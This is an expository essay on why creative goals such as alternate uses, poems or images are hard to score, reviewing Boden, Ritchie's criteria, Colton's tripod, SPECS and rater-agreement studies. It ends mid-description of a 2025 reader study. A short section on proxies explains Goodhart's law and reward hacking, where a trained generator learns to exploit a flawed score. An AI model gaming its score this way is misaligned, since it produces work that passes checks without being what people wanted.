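# Specifying Value in Open-Ended Generation When Novelty and Usefulness Conflict

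## What makes a creative goal hard to specify

In open-ended generation, a computer program produces stories, tunes, images, recipes or ideas in response to a request that has no answer key and that many different results could satisfy. Researchers call these results artefacts. People usually want an artefact that is both new and good. Developers also need a score, so that they can compare programs or let a program improve without a person inspecting every result. Turning what people want into a score is hard, even when the request is very small.

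Psychologists have long used the Alternate Uses Task, which goes back to J. P. Guilford. A person hears the name of an everyday object and lists unusual uses for it. If the object is a brick, one answer is to build a wall, which works but is already familiar to everyone. Another is to use the brick as a float for a fishing line, which few people would think of, but the brick would sink. A better answer is to stand thick candles on it, since a brick is heavy and flat and does not burn. That answer comes from one of the two highest-ranked people in *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity test for humans and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write their own).

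Most readers will prefer the candle stand to the wall and the float, but it is harder to write a rule that captures why and also applies to new answers. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, includes a prompt meant to do this. In the prompt, less creative means closer to common use and "unfeasible/imaginary", while more creative means unexpected and also practical. The candle stand fits the second description, but the prompt gives no way to rank the wall against the float, because the wall is common and practical while the float is unexpected and impossible.

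### The standard definition and Boden's three criteria

The prompt is a loose version of what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity. *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) quotes Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's 2012 wording: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Other authors write "novel" or "unusual" for the first requirement and "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" for the second. As early as 1953, the psychologist Morris Stein described creative work as novel work that people accept as tenable, useful or satisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Creativity* (2023) traces the reason for a second requirement to Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense".

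In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden says a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new without being surprising. Propping open a greenhouse door with a brick may be a use that nobody in a given study wrote down, but it would surprise no one. Boden separates three kinds of surprise. An idea may be merely improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race. It may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed was possible. Or it may have seemed impossible until somebody changed the rules of the style. Some experiments also measure surprise separately. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which tests a method for making language models more inventive, had people rate uses for bricks, paperclips and forks on originality, surprise and utility.

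"New" also needs a qualification, and Boden's has become standard. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is valuable, surprising and new to the person who had it. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her comparison is P-creative because she came up with it herself, but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had already made it. The distinction matters for programs because a researcher testing for P-creativity has to know what went into the program, while one testing for H-creativity has to know what the rest of the world has already made.

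Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new" and three of "surprising", but writes that nobody could say how many "valuable" has. Aesthetic values are hard to notice in oneself and harder to put into words. They also differ between cultures and go out of date, as the beehive hairdo did. Some scholars would therefore drop value from the definition of creativity. Abraham cites the psychologist Robert Weisberg, who argues that judgments of value shift so much over time that any classification built on them will be unreliable. Weisberg describes the difficulty fairly, but dropping value would make the definition too broad. As Abraham also notes, early researchers had already seen that ignorance, randomness and delusion produce rare answers too, and a definition based on originality alone would have to include them.

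A better solution is to define value relative to a purpose. Philosophers arrived at this idea by considering an ingenious instrument of torture, which seems creative although nothing about it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut argues that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject even this condition, arguing that an elaborate torture device could still be creative if it killed its victims too quickly to torture them. Gaut's version is the workable one for designing a scoring method, because it at least identifies what to measure, which is how well the artefact does what artefacts of its kind are for.

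Runco himself no longer thinks the two requirements are enough. In Runco (2025), *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, he argues that if AI output can satisfy them, the definition must be too liberal, and he would also require authenticity and intention from the maker. Those additions concern how an artefact was made, so they would settle whether a program should be called creative, but not which of two stories is better.

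### The parts of a specification

Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, found that most theories of the creative process contain a loop between producing ideas and evaluating them. Many programs use the same loop. Specifying it for a machine takes at least six parts, and each involves a decision that is easy to overlook.

Specifying a creative goal requires a generator, the program that produces the artefacts, and a reference set, the existing works against which an artefact's novelty is judged. If the task is to think of uses for a brick, the reference set could be the 1,739 uses from 240 people that *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) analyses. The choice of reference set affects whether an idea counts as new. One person suggested using a brick to tamp down soil in a fence-post hole, which may seem new compared with a few hundred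 answers from volunteers but familiar compared with a builders' manual.

The next step is to measure novelty and usefulness. Novelty could simply be the share of people in the reference set who did not give the same answer. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), a paper on getting more varied ideas from language models, includes a five-point scale for usefulness. A use that is impossible to realise scores 1, and the scale's example is using a book as a fishing float. A use that needs no adaptation scores 5, as does the object's intended use. The wall therefore scores 5, and a program optimised only for usefulness could not score higher by proposing anything else.

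The specification also needs a rule for combining the two measures. Simply adding them works badly. If the wall scores 5 for usefulness and 1 for novelty, and the float scores 1 and 5, both total 6, the same as an answer that scores 3 on both. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, raise the same objection using an aeroplane built of cinderblocks and a reinvented wheel, each of which can get a high total by scoring well on only one quality. The standard definition requires both qualities but doesn't specify how much of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

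A panel of experts, a crowd of paid raters, a formula or another language model may apply the measures, and different judges can rate the same artefact differently. Abraham points out that creativity research nearly always asks the recipients of an idea to judge it and hardly ever asks the person who had it. For a program that writes to order, the recipients are probably the right people to ask, but someone still has to decide which recipients.

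The last part, a training process, is optional. It changes the generator step by step so that its artefacts score higher. A faulty score produces a misleading ranking, and training on that score also makes the generator produce artefacts that reflect the fault.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each measure in such a specification is a proxy, a quantity that someone can compute or collect in place of what they want. The five-point usefulness scale shows how the two can differ. One of the two top-ranked language models in *AGC-Bench* generated the idea of wrapping the brick in foil and hanging it from the ceiling as a private asteroid. Anyone with foil and strong cord can do that, so the idea would score well on the scale, which measures whether the brick can do the job but not whether the job is worth doing. Lamb and colleagues make a similar point about whole tests. A program called OROC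 can pass an Alternate Uses test by comparing stored facts about what objects are for and what they are made of. Since it does no other creative work, they doubt that its success is a useful proxy for general creative ability. They add that its makers never claimed it was.

An imperfect proxy is often good enough for comparing things that nobody made to score well on it. But according to Goodhart's law, once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. In the brick example, rarity is a reasonable sign of cleverness among answers that people write in good faith, because they discard most of their own nonsense before writing anything down. A program searching for the rarest possible answer doesn't filter out nonsense, and a string of random letters is rarer than any candle stand, so rarity stops being a sign of cleverness. The more intensively the program searches, the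 more likely it is to end on answers that score well for the wrong reason. When a training process does the searching, researchers call this reward hacking.

An older case shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a new idea when novelty is part of the aim. Colton and Wiggins's 2012 survey, *Computational Creativity*, describes a painting program that used artificial evolution to arrange hundreds of rectangles into a city skyline. The program varied its arrangements at random, scored each with a formula called a fitness function, and bred the next generation from the high scorers. The researchers first wrote the formula by hand, then had a second program invent ten new ones. One of these gave high scores only to pictures with more buildings in the centre. It didn't require buildings to stand on the ground, and the program stacked them on top of one another. An architect would call the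 result an error, but Colton and Wiggins welcomed it as a novel, if modest, idea, and the score gave no basis for choosing between these judgments.

They also mention that, in work of this kind, artefacts in the second tenth of the population by fitness were often more interesting than those in the first. They give no figures, so this is only an observation from practice. Still, one would expect this pattern if the fitness formula matched viewers' judgements over most of the range but diverged from them near the maximum.

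### Why a chess program does not have this problem

A chess program's goal can be stated completely, because the rules define checkmate and spectators' opinions don't affect the result. The program can still play in original ways. Boden (2009) recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity* that IBM's Deep Blue once played so unlike a computer that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, accused its makers of cheating. But nobody had to score the moves for novelty, since only the result of the game counted. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, are similar. A translation is correct if the machine then does what the code prescribes, and correct translations can be ranked by speed, with no credit for novelty.

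Such programs do use proxies internally. In the middle of a game, a chess program has to estimate which side is ahead, and the estimate can be wrong. The end of the game exposes the mistake, but a poem has no final result that would expose a wrong estimate of its quality.

Boden discusses two experiments from the early 1990s that come close to a controlled comparison, because both used artificial evolution. Danny Hillis evolved a procedure for sorting numbers. A machine can check whether a list is in order, so selection could run automatically. Karl Sims evolved images. His program showed twelve at a time, and a person picked one or two as parents of the next batch. Producing variations was easy in both cases, but Sims wrote no fitness function because he did not know which visual properties to favour.

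How hard a creative goal is to specify depends on whether somebody can write down the test for it beforehand, not on whether it belongs to science or art. Evolutionary programs have helped design molecules and locate leaks in oil pipelines, where engineers can state the criteria. A program called JAPE makes punning riddles of the kind children like ("What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer"), which it can do because its developers could write down what makes a pun fit each of a few joke patterns. But philosophers of science have long tried and failed to say exactly what makes a theory simple or elegant.

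### An old problem in computational creativity

Computational creativity is the branch of AI research that builds programs whose behaviour unbiased observers would call creative. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, usually taken as the start of AI, already mentioned creativity. The painter Harold Cohen worked on AARON, a drawing program whose pictures have hung in major galleries, from the late 1960s. Colton and Wiggins describe these early efforts as isolated and date the organised field to about the turn of the century.

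Researchers in computational creativity faced the specification problem long before language models because they had to spell everything out for their programs. A program can combine stored ideas at random "till kingdom come", as Boden puts it, but it is hard to make it discard the uninteresting combinations. People can do this without thinking because they draw on a lifetime of knowledge about the world. In practice, the programmer often did the discarding. Colton and Wiggins imagine a programmer who finds one in a thousand of a program's poems fit to publish, and they argue that this person deserves much of the credit for the resulting anthology. When Colton's group left more of the choices to a poetry program, letting it invent its own templates and its own standard for selecting results, it wrote poems that readers would consider worse than those from a simpler version that filled in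 templates.

Colton and Wiggins think it is a mistake to treat composing a sonata as a problem to be solved, which would make optimisation the wrong tool. They deliberately leave value out of their definition of the field so that programs can invent their own standards. This has some force as a view of art, but it is less useful for deciding whether a program has improved, and someone must still judge whether the invented standards are any good. As late as 2018, Lamb and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate a creative system, though there were many proposals. Among the earliest and most influential were the criteria that Graeme Ritchie began to publish in 2001.

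## The first checklists for judging creative programs

Researchers cannot test which programming methods lead to creative results until someone defines what counts as a creative result. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed formulas that an assessor applies to a program's output while ignoring how the program works. People mostly judge human artists this way, since nobody can inspect a painter's thoughts. Ritchie also wanted to avoid circularity. If the definition of creativity already favours artificial evolution, for example, an experiment based on that definition cannot show that artificial evolution leads to creativity.

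### Typicality before novelty

Ritchie starts with the set of basic items, meaning everything of the right data type. For a program that writes limericks, every finite sequence of words and punctuation marks is a basic item, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Each item the program produces gets two ratings between 0 and 1, normally from human judges. The typicality rating, *typ*, measures how clearly the item is a limerick, and the value rating, *val*, measures how good it is.

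The makers of JAPE, the punning-riddle program, had already run a test of this kind. They asked children whether each riddle was a joke and how funny it was. *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (Colton, Pease and Ritchie, 2001) reports that the children on average accepted the riddles as jokes and found them fairly funny, though less funny than those in published joke books.

Ritchie's framework has no separate rating for novelty, for two reasons. Discussions of human creativity take it for granted that a poem is recognizable as one, but the output of poetry programs at the time often wasn't. Ritchie therefore wanted to know whether a program was doing its basic job before asking whether it did anything new. He also worried that judges asked to rate a poem's originality would compare it with every poem they knew. They would then be assessing whether it was new to history (H-creativity),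 when he wanted to know whether it was new to the program (P-creativity).

So he defines novelty through two other properties. An item may be novel because it has low typicality, meaning that it departs from the norms of its genre, or because it lies outside the inspiring set, *I*, the known examples that guided the program's construction. A conventional limerick that the designer had never seen is novel only in the second sense. In an earlier version of the framework, *Assessing Creativity* (Ritchie, 2001), the designer selects these examples from all the basic items and then constructs a program from them. The items produced by one or more runs form the output set, *R*.

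The inspiring set is included because people often suspect that a program's best results were built in. AM, a mathematical discovery program from the 1970s, seemed to move from set theory to number theory on its own, but later critics traced the move to carefully crafted knowledge that its author had supplied. Colton and colleagues suggested testing for such fine-tuning by removing a piece of the program's knowledge, running the program again and seeing which valuable results disappear. The number of lost results that were in the inspiring set is then divided by the number that were not. A ratio above 1 means that piece of knowledge did more to reproduce known work than to find anything new.

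### The eighteen criteria

Suppose a designer builds a limerick program around five published limericks. In one run it produces ten texts, and a panel rates them.

| Text | *typ* | *val* | In the inspiring set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | no |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | no |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | no |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | no |
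| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | no |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |

Texts 1 and 2 are word-for-word copies. Text 7 stops a line early, which makes it funnier, and text 10 is a jumble of words. The assessor also has to choose three cut-offs, which Ritchie calls α, β and γ. A text counts as typical if its typicality is at least α (0.7 in this example), as untypical if its typicality is at most β (0.4), and as good if its value is at least γ (0.7).

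Ritchie published fourteen criteria in 2001. In 2007 he added four and revised two whose formulas could divide by zero. The revised versions are 8a and 10a in the table below. Nearly all the criteria are either an average rating or one group of items as a share of another. "New" means outside the inspiring set.

| Criterion | Quantity | Invented program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average typicality | 0.61 |
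| 2 | typical items, as a share of all output | 0.60 |
| 3 | average value | 0.54 |
| 4 | good items, as a share of all output | 0.50 |
| 5 | good typical items, as a share of typical items | 0.50 |
| 6 | good untypical items, as a share of all output | 0.20 |
| 7 | good untypical items, as a share of untypical items | 0.50 |
| 8a | good untypical items, as a share of good items | 0.40 |
| 9 | share of the inspiring set that the program reproduces | 0.40 |
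| 10a | new items, as a share of all output | 0.80 |
| 11 | average typicality of new items | 0.53 |
| 12 | average value of new items | 0.50 |
| 13 | new typical items, as a share of all output | 0.40 |
| 14 | new good items, as a share of all output | 0.40 |
| 15 | new typical items, as a share of new items | 0.50 |
| 16 | new good items, as a share of new items | 0.50 |
| 17 | new, good and typical items, as a share of new items | 0.25 |
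| 18 | new, good and untypical items, as a share of new items | 0.25 |

For criterion 1, the ten typicality ratings add up to 6.1, so their average is 0.61. For criterion 5, three of the six typical texts (2, 3 and 6) are good, which gives 3/6. Criterion 6 is the share of all texts that are good but untypical, which is 2/10 (texts 7 and 8). Texts 9 and 10 are even less typical but don't count because they are bad, so the program cannot raise this figure by producing gibberish. Criterion 10a is 1 minus the share of copies, or 1 − 2/10. Criterion 18 is the same share as criterion 6 but with the two copies left out, or 2/8.

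High scores on some criteria tend to mean low scores on others. A program that wrote ten competent, ordinary limericks would get 1 on criterion 2 and 0 on criterion 6. Ritchie sees no contradiction in this, because writing recognisable limericks and breaking the form successfully are different achievements. In his original version, a program met a criterion if its score exceeded a further threshold, θ, but he later thought the scores themselves might be more informative, as a profile of what the program does. Ritchie doesn't recommend weights for the criteria, so an assessor who wants a single score from the profile has to choose them.

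The profile is also sensitive to the cut-offs. If the assessor raises γ from 0.7 to 0.8, texts 3 and 6 no longer count as good, so criterion 5 falls from 0.50 to 0.17 and criterion 8a rises from 0.40 to 0.67. The same ten texts with the same ratings now seem to come from a program with little skill at conventional texts and a talent for unconventional ones.

### The criteria on real programs

Pablo Gervás ran into this problem in 2002, when he applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse. Volunteers rated 168 stanzas for correct syntax and aesthetic quality. Ritchie reports that 24% of all the stanzas and 12% of the atypical ones counted as good when every cut-off was 0.7. Lowering the quality cut-off to 0.3 raised these figures to 68% and 45%. When every cut-off was 0.5, none of the atypical stanzas counted as good. Gervás suggested that assessors should perhaps fix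 the cut-offs beforehand to suit the genre or the program's purpose.

The inspiring set had little effect on the results of this test. It consisted of one sixteenth-century sonnet, from which WASP took its line patterns and much of its vocabulary. No stanza copied the sonnet exactly, so every stanza counted as new, and criteria 11 to 14 gave the same results as criteria 1 to 4.

A second set of tests, by Pereira and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on how "good" is defined. Their program Dupond paraphrases sentences by swapping words. They measured value by whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning and, separately, by whether it was easier to understand. For one version of the program, half the paraphrases kept the meaning, but only one in twenty was easier to understand.

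The evaluation of Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", used no human judges. It defined value as how well a result met the goal that already guided the program's own search. The creatures Divago invented had an average value of 1.0, the maximum. Ritchie objects that success on these terms is like success in producing a class timetable, where a program can check for itself whether it has finished. The score shows that the search worked, but not whether anybody would like the creatures.

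In a fourth case, Haenen and Rauchas tested a melody generator and concluded that it could produce creative melodies because one of its 21 pieces was atypical but good. One piece is weak evidence, but they chose a better cut-off for quality, the average rating that their judges gave to melodies by human composers. Eight of the 21 pieces exceeded it. Ritchie recommends setting the other cut-offs the same way, since this at least ties them to something outside the program.

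His main complaint about these studies is that they treated the criteria as a test with fourteen equally important points, and sometimes changed what the ratings meant while keeping the formulas. He had intended assessors to choose among the criteria and give reasons for their choices. But *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) points out that this freedom lets evaluators give the most weight to whichever criteria their own program does well on.

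The ratings themselves pose another difficulty. Lamb and colleagues report that Pereira's group found ratings of typicality and quality were not independent, and that their own group found much the same with non-expert judges. If people rate an item lower partly because it is untypical, good but untypical items will be scarce in the data however inventive the program is, and the program will score too low on criteria 6 to 8a and 18.

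### Judging the process and the audience

Other researchers thought Ritchie had left out too much. In *Evaluating machine creativity*, Pease, Winterstein and Colton (2001) proposed assessing a program's input and process as well as its output. They collected several possible measures of novelty, including distance from the inspiring set, improbability, complexity compared with other items, and how novel people judge an item to be. For value, they considered whether the item achieves its creator's goal and how an audience responds emotionally, and they gave five formulas for the emotional response.

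These formulas can rank the same pictures differently. Suppose ten people rate a picture between −3 and 3, and two give it 3 while eight give it −1. Its average rating is −0.2, but the average of its positive ratings is 3. A second picture that everybody rates 1 scores higher on the plain average but lower on the average of positive ratings. Pease and colleagues offered both formulas without much discussion of when to use which. Ritchie also complains that they never explained why a complex artefact should count as novel. Their list is a useful inventory of things to measure, but an assessor still has to decide which of them matter.

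Colton (2008) made a stronger case against judging output alone in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*. He imagines an art-lover at an exhibition looking at two paintings of seemingly random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, its colour shows how she feels about that friend, and its position shows how close they are. The other says he dabbed the paint on at random. A week later the art-lover returns to buy the painting about friendship, cannot tell which one it is, and leaves with neither. Colton thinks it reasonable to prefer one painting although the two look alike. If he is right, no formula that takes only the finished picture as input can fully capture what this buyer values.

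Colton's alternative, the creative tripod, holds that software deserves to be called creative only if people perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in its behaviour. A painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would at best imitate other people. AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, fails the test because it cannot judge its own pictures, which Cohen sorted himself. NEvAr, which evolves images, passes because it scores its own results with a fitness function. Colton did not yet claim that his own program, The Painting Fool, showed all three qualities at once.

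NEvAr shows a weakness in Colton's tripod. To pass his test for appreciation, a program's use of a fitness function only has to look like appreciation, even if the function is a poor guide to what anybody likes. Oliver Bown, whom Lamb and colleagues cite, objects that the tripod's three terms cannot be told apart from "trivial pseudo-versions of themselves". Jordanous adds that Colton judged his own programs and did not say who else should decide.

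By 2011 Colton and his co-authors were measuring the effect on an audience directly. In *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, Pease and Colton criticised tests that ask people to tell computer art from human art, partly because the tests allow no interaction with the artist and encourage imitation. In their alternative, the IDEA (Iterative Development-Execution-Appreciation) model, an assessor estimates two effects of a creative act on an ideal audience: wellbeing, which is how much people like the result, and cognitive effort, which is how much work they are prepared to put into understanding it.

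This model uses both the average wellbeing and its spread. The picture that two people loved and eight disliked would count as divisive, whereas Ritchie's criterion 3 averages the ratings and so hides the disagreement. Pease and Colton define similar measures for shock, instant appeal and acquired taste. IDEA therefore provides good terms for describing how an audience responds. It is weaker as a specification of value, because someone still has to decide whether a divisive picture is better than a popular one, and Jordanous notes that the preferences built into the model are not fully justified.

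### Fourteen components of creativity

By then, researchers had several methods to choose from but rarely used them. Jordanous surveyed 75 papers describing supposedly creative programs and found that only a third evaluated how creative the program was. Half had no section on evaluation of any kind. Ritchie's criteria appeared in four papers and the tripod in five.

Her own method, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS), requires researchers to state what creativity means for the program in question, turn that statement into standards, and test the program against each one. To help with the definition, she identified 694 words that were unusually common in academic writing about creativity compared with other writing, and grouped them into fourteen components. Besides originality and value, these are social interaction, competence in the field, intention and emotional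 involvement, persistence, variety and experimentation, dealing with uncertainty, spontaneity, independence, development over time, self-evaluation, general intellect and the ability to produce results.

Jordanous tried the method on four programs that improvise music. She first gave people a questionnaire about creativity in improvisation and weighted each component by its favourable mentions minus its unfavourable ones. Social interaction received 14.9% of the weight, intention and emotional involvement 13.9%, and competence 12.5%. Originality and value, the two halves of the standard definition of creativity, received 5.8% and 5.1%, or about a ninth of the total together. Counting mentions is a rough way to measure importance, though, because people may not bother to say that good improvisation should sound good.

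Six judges, all improvisers with some training or experience in programming, then each studied two of the programs and rated them from 0 to 10 on every component. GenJam, which plays jazz solos, came first with a weighted mean of 5.0, followed by Voyager with 3.3, Impro-Visor with 2.5 and GAmprovising with 2.4. Jordanous's weighting limited the highest possible mean to about 7.1, so GenJam did better than a score of 5.0 out of 10 would imply.

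Only three judges rated each program, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. One found GAmprovising very original, while two others thought its originality trivial. The judges' comments were probably more useful than the ranking. Impro-Visor's makers, for instance, could see from them that their program had a lot of musical knowledge but was weak at interaction, the criterion with the largest weight. The other evaluation methods that Jordanous tried gave broadly similar rankings but less of this detail. Evaluators using SPECS still have to decide what counts as creative, but they must write their decision down before they see the results, which makes it harder to adjust in a program's favour.

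### RASTER, a program designed to pass

In a 2008 thought experiment, Dan Ventura asked whether a plainly uncreative program could satisfy both Ritchie's criteria and Colton's tripod. *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* describes RASTER, a program that makes black-and-white images of 450 by 350 pixels. RASTER sets every pixel at random, picks a random picture from the web, reduces it to black and white and measures how much the two images differ. If the difference is small enough, RASTER outputs its random image. Otherwise it starts again with a new image and a new picture.

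There are more than 10^47,000 possible images of this size, so RASTER would take far too long to produce a result. But as the permitted difference shrinks towards zero, any output will be a recognisable picture. Since the task is only to make recognisable images, Ventura uses recognisability as the rating for both typicality and value. He also gives RASTER an empty inspiring set. Most of the eighteen criteria then duplicate others, become undefined or drop to zero, because no image can be high and low on the same rating. He counts three as still applicable: average value (criterion 3), the share of good items (4) and the share of new items (10a). RASTER gets the maximum score on all three.

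A variant, iRASTER, gets results sooner by recombining and mutating a set of example images instead of starting from random pixels. The examples form an inspiring set, so seven criteria now apply. iRASTER meets six of them and fails only criterion 9, which requires copies of the examples. Ventura argues that both programs also pass the tripod, because random search counts as imagination, comparing images with a web picture counts as appreciation, and producing images counts as skill.

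Ventura does not believe that RASTER is creative, though he is less certain about iRASTER. He suggests requiring programs to satisfy a wider variety of criteria, and adding a nineteenth that compares the number of finished items with the number of discarded attempts. The new criterion would certainly exclude RASTER, but it measures a program's efficiency, and discarding many attempts does not make the finished work worse.

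Lamb and colleagues reply that Ventura's set-up makes much of the framework unusable. Because he defines typicality and quality identically, the criteria that measure a difference between them cannot detect one, and the criteria that involve an inspiring set do not apply to RASTER. Ventura had already rejected the objection that the web pictures are an inspiring set, arguing that they do not guide the search. This is hard to accept, because Ritchie's description of an inspiring set includes a store of known examples that drives a program's computation, and in RASTER the web pictures alone determine which images come out.

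If the web pictures do count as part of the inspiring set, RASTER's success largely disappears. In the extreme case, every output is a copy of a picture in that set, so criterion 10a falls from 1 to 0 and there are no new items to assess under criteria 11 to 18. Separating the two ratings would weaken the results further. A random web photograph reduced to black and white may be recognisable, but few people would call it a good picture, so RASTER might no longer meet criteria 3 and 4.

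Even so, Ritchie's rules allow an empty inspiring set and do not require the two ratings to differ, so an assessor who wanted RASTER to pass could make the same choices Ventura did. Ventura is right that a program can satisfy the applicable criteria without being creative, but Ritchie never claimed otherwise.

Even with both corrections, a near-copy of a known example still counts as new. Suppose RASTER accepts any image that differs from a web picture by up to a dozen pixels. No viewer would notice the difference, but nearly every output would lie outside the inspiring set, and criterion 10a would return almost to 1. WASP's stanzas counted as new for the same reason, even though they borrowed their patterns and words from a single sonnet. Ritchie saw the problem and suggested treating everything within a certain distance of a known example as a copy, but did not specify how to measure the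 distance between two pictures or two poems.

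## How far people agree on what is creative

The checklists all rely on people's ratings at some point, so a score can agree with human judgment only as far as people agree with one another. For example, if one panel rates a limerick 0.9 for value and another rates it 0.2, no formula can match both.

### Agreement among experts

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Teresa Amabile based a method of measuring creativity on such agreement. In her Consensual Assessment Technique, a researcher asks several people who know a field well to rate the creativity of a set of works, without defining creativity for them. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists her other rules. The task must be open-ended and lead to a product that people can judge. The judges work independently, see the products in random order, and compare them with one another instead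 of with an outside standard. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check whether they judged creativity separately from those qualities.

The researcher then calculates how closely the judges agree. If they agree well, their average rating becomes the measure of creativity; otherwise, the researcher has no usable measure.

The technique needs no theory of creativity. *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance for Novice Jazz Improvisers*, a brain-stimulation experiment that used the technique, notes that people in creative fields judge work the same way in practice, and that earlier studies of musical improvisation found high agreement. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories Using Very Small Training Samples* calls the technique a "gold standard".

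But experts do not always agree. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five judges who taught haiku or language rated haiku written by undergraduates. Their agreement was below 0.20 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and the researchers dropped the haiku from their analysis.

Even when judges agree closely, their ratings have limits as a score. Judges compare the works in one batch with each other, so a 6 in one study may be equivalent to a 4 in another, and neither rating measures how good the next batch is. A program that keeps producing new poems would need new panels of judges, or a score that imitates the old panels. Judges may also agree because they went to the same kind of school, which would make their ratings predictable but not necessarily right for anyone else.

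### Novice poems against professional ones

Experts are expensive, and researchers in computational creativity have often used volunteers or paid crowds instead. In *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) tested whether a checklist of what to look for could make up for a rater's lack of training, using human-written poems whose quality they thought they already knew.

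Lamb and colleagues collected 90 short contemporary poems. Thirty came from *Poetry Magazine*, a long-established professional journal, and thirty from fifteen lesser-known online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The last thirty came from a beginners' section of an online critique forum, excluding any that a moderator had praised. The researchers assumed that magazine editors can recognise creative poetry, which they admit is debatable.

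They then turned four checklists into questionnaires: Ritchie's typicality and quality, the novelty and value criteria from Pease's group, Colton's tripod and the IDEA model. Each criterion had one positively and one negatively worded statement, such as "This is a high quality poem" and "I don't think this is a very good poem". The two answers together gave a score from −4 to 4. Crowd workers in the United States saw six poems at a time with the questions from one checklist, and every poem received 20 responses per checklist.

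| Criterion (checklist) | *Poetry Magazine* | Minor magazines | Novices | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality (Ritchie) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 | yes |
| Quality (Ritchie) | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 | yes |
| Wellbeing (IDEA) | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 | yes |
| Cognitive effort (IDEA) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 | yes |
| Skill (tripod) | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 | yes |
| Appreciation (tripod) | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.68 | yes |
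| Imagination (tripod) | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.07 | no |
| Value (Pease) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 | no |
| Novelty (Pease) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 | yes |

The novices scored significantly higher than the professionals on six of the nine criteria. The raters even judged the novices to be more skilled and more knowledgeable about poetry. Novelty was the only criterion on which the groups ranked significantly in the expected order. Carelessness cannot explain these results, because random answers would have given all three groups about the same average. Test questions and bonuses for attention did not change the pattern.

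The exact figures call for some caution, though. The statements for quality and value were identically worded, but different groups answered them, alongside different questions. The novice poems averaged 1.40 in one group and 0.72 in the other. Both groups' ratings put the three sets of poems in the same order, so the preference for novices looks more dependable than its size.

Lamb and colleagues suspected that the professional poems were too difficult. *Poetry Magazine* publishes a discussion guide to help readers with its allusions, but the crowd workers had no such help. So the researchers ran a second experiment with poems for children, ten by published authors such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs on a family poetry website. The preference for amateurs disappeared. The published poems scored higher on most criteria, for example 0.77 against 0.08 for quality, but none of the differences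 was significant. The researchers calculated that they would have needed hundreds of poems to detect differences of this size.

### What the novelty ratings measured

The published children's poems and the amateur ones scored nearly the same on novelty, at 0.24 and 0.32. Lamb and colleagues conclude that the crowd in the first experiment probably rated poems as novel, or unlike others they had seen, when they couldn't understand them. Professional poems for adults are harder to understand.

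This is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether readers found the poems hard to understand. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the result. Half of the novelty score came from the statement "This poem is clichéd", and beginners' poems may well contain more clichés. If so, the crowd correctly noticed the clichés and liked the poems anyway.

The correlations between criteria support the view that the raters had one overall impression of each poem. Across both experiments, correlations between criteria other than novelty ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. The correlation between skill and appreciation, which Colton meant as separate legs of his tripod, reached 0.99. A reviewer suggested a more favorable interpretation, that the criteria rise and fall together because they all measure parts of creativity. But with a correlation of 0.99, a researcher who has ratings for one quality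 learns almost nothing more from ratings for the other.

Novelty did not correlate significantly with any other criterion. Its correlation with typicality was about −0.05, though it would be expected to be strongly negative if people treated the two as opposites. This fits poorly with one of Ritchie's two senses of novelty, in which an untypical item counts as novel. These raters could consider a poem a clear example of a poem and still find it unlike any they had read.

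### Trained readers and general readers

The 2015 experiment had no expert raters, so it compared the crowd with editors' choices. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same texts to experts and general readers. They had 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and three language models from 2024 write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not judge their own work.

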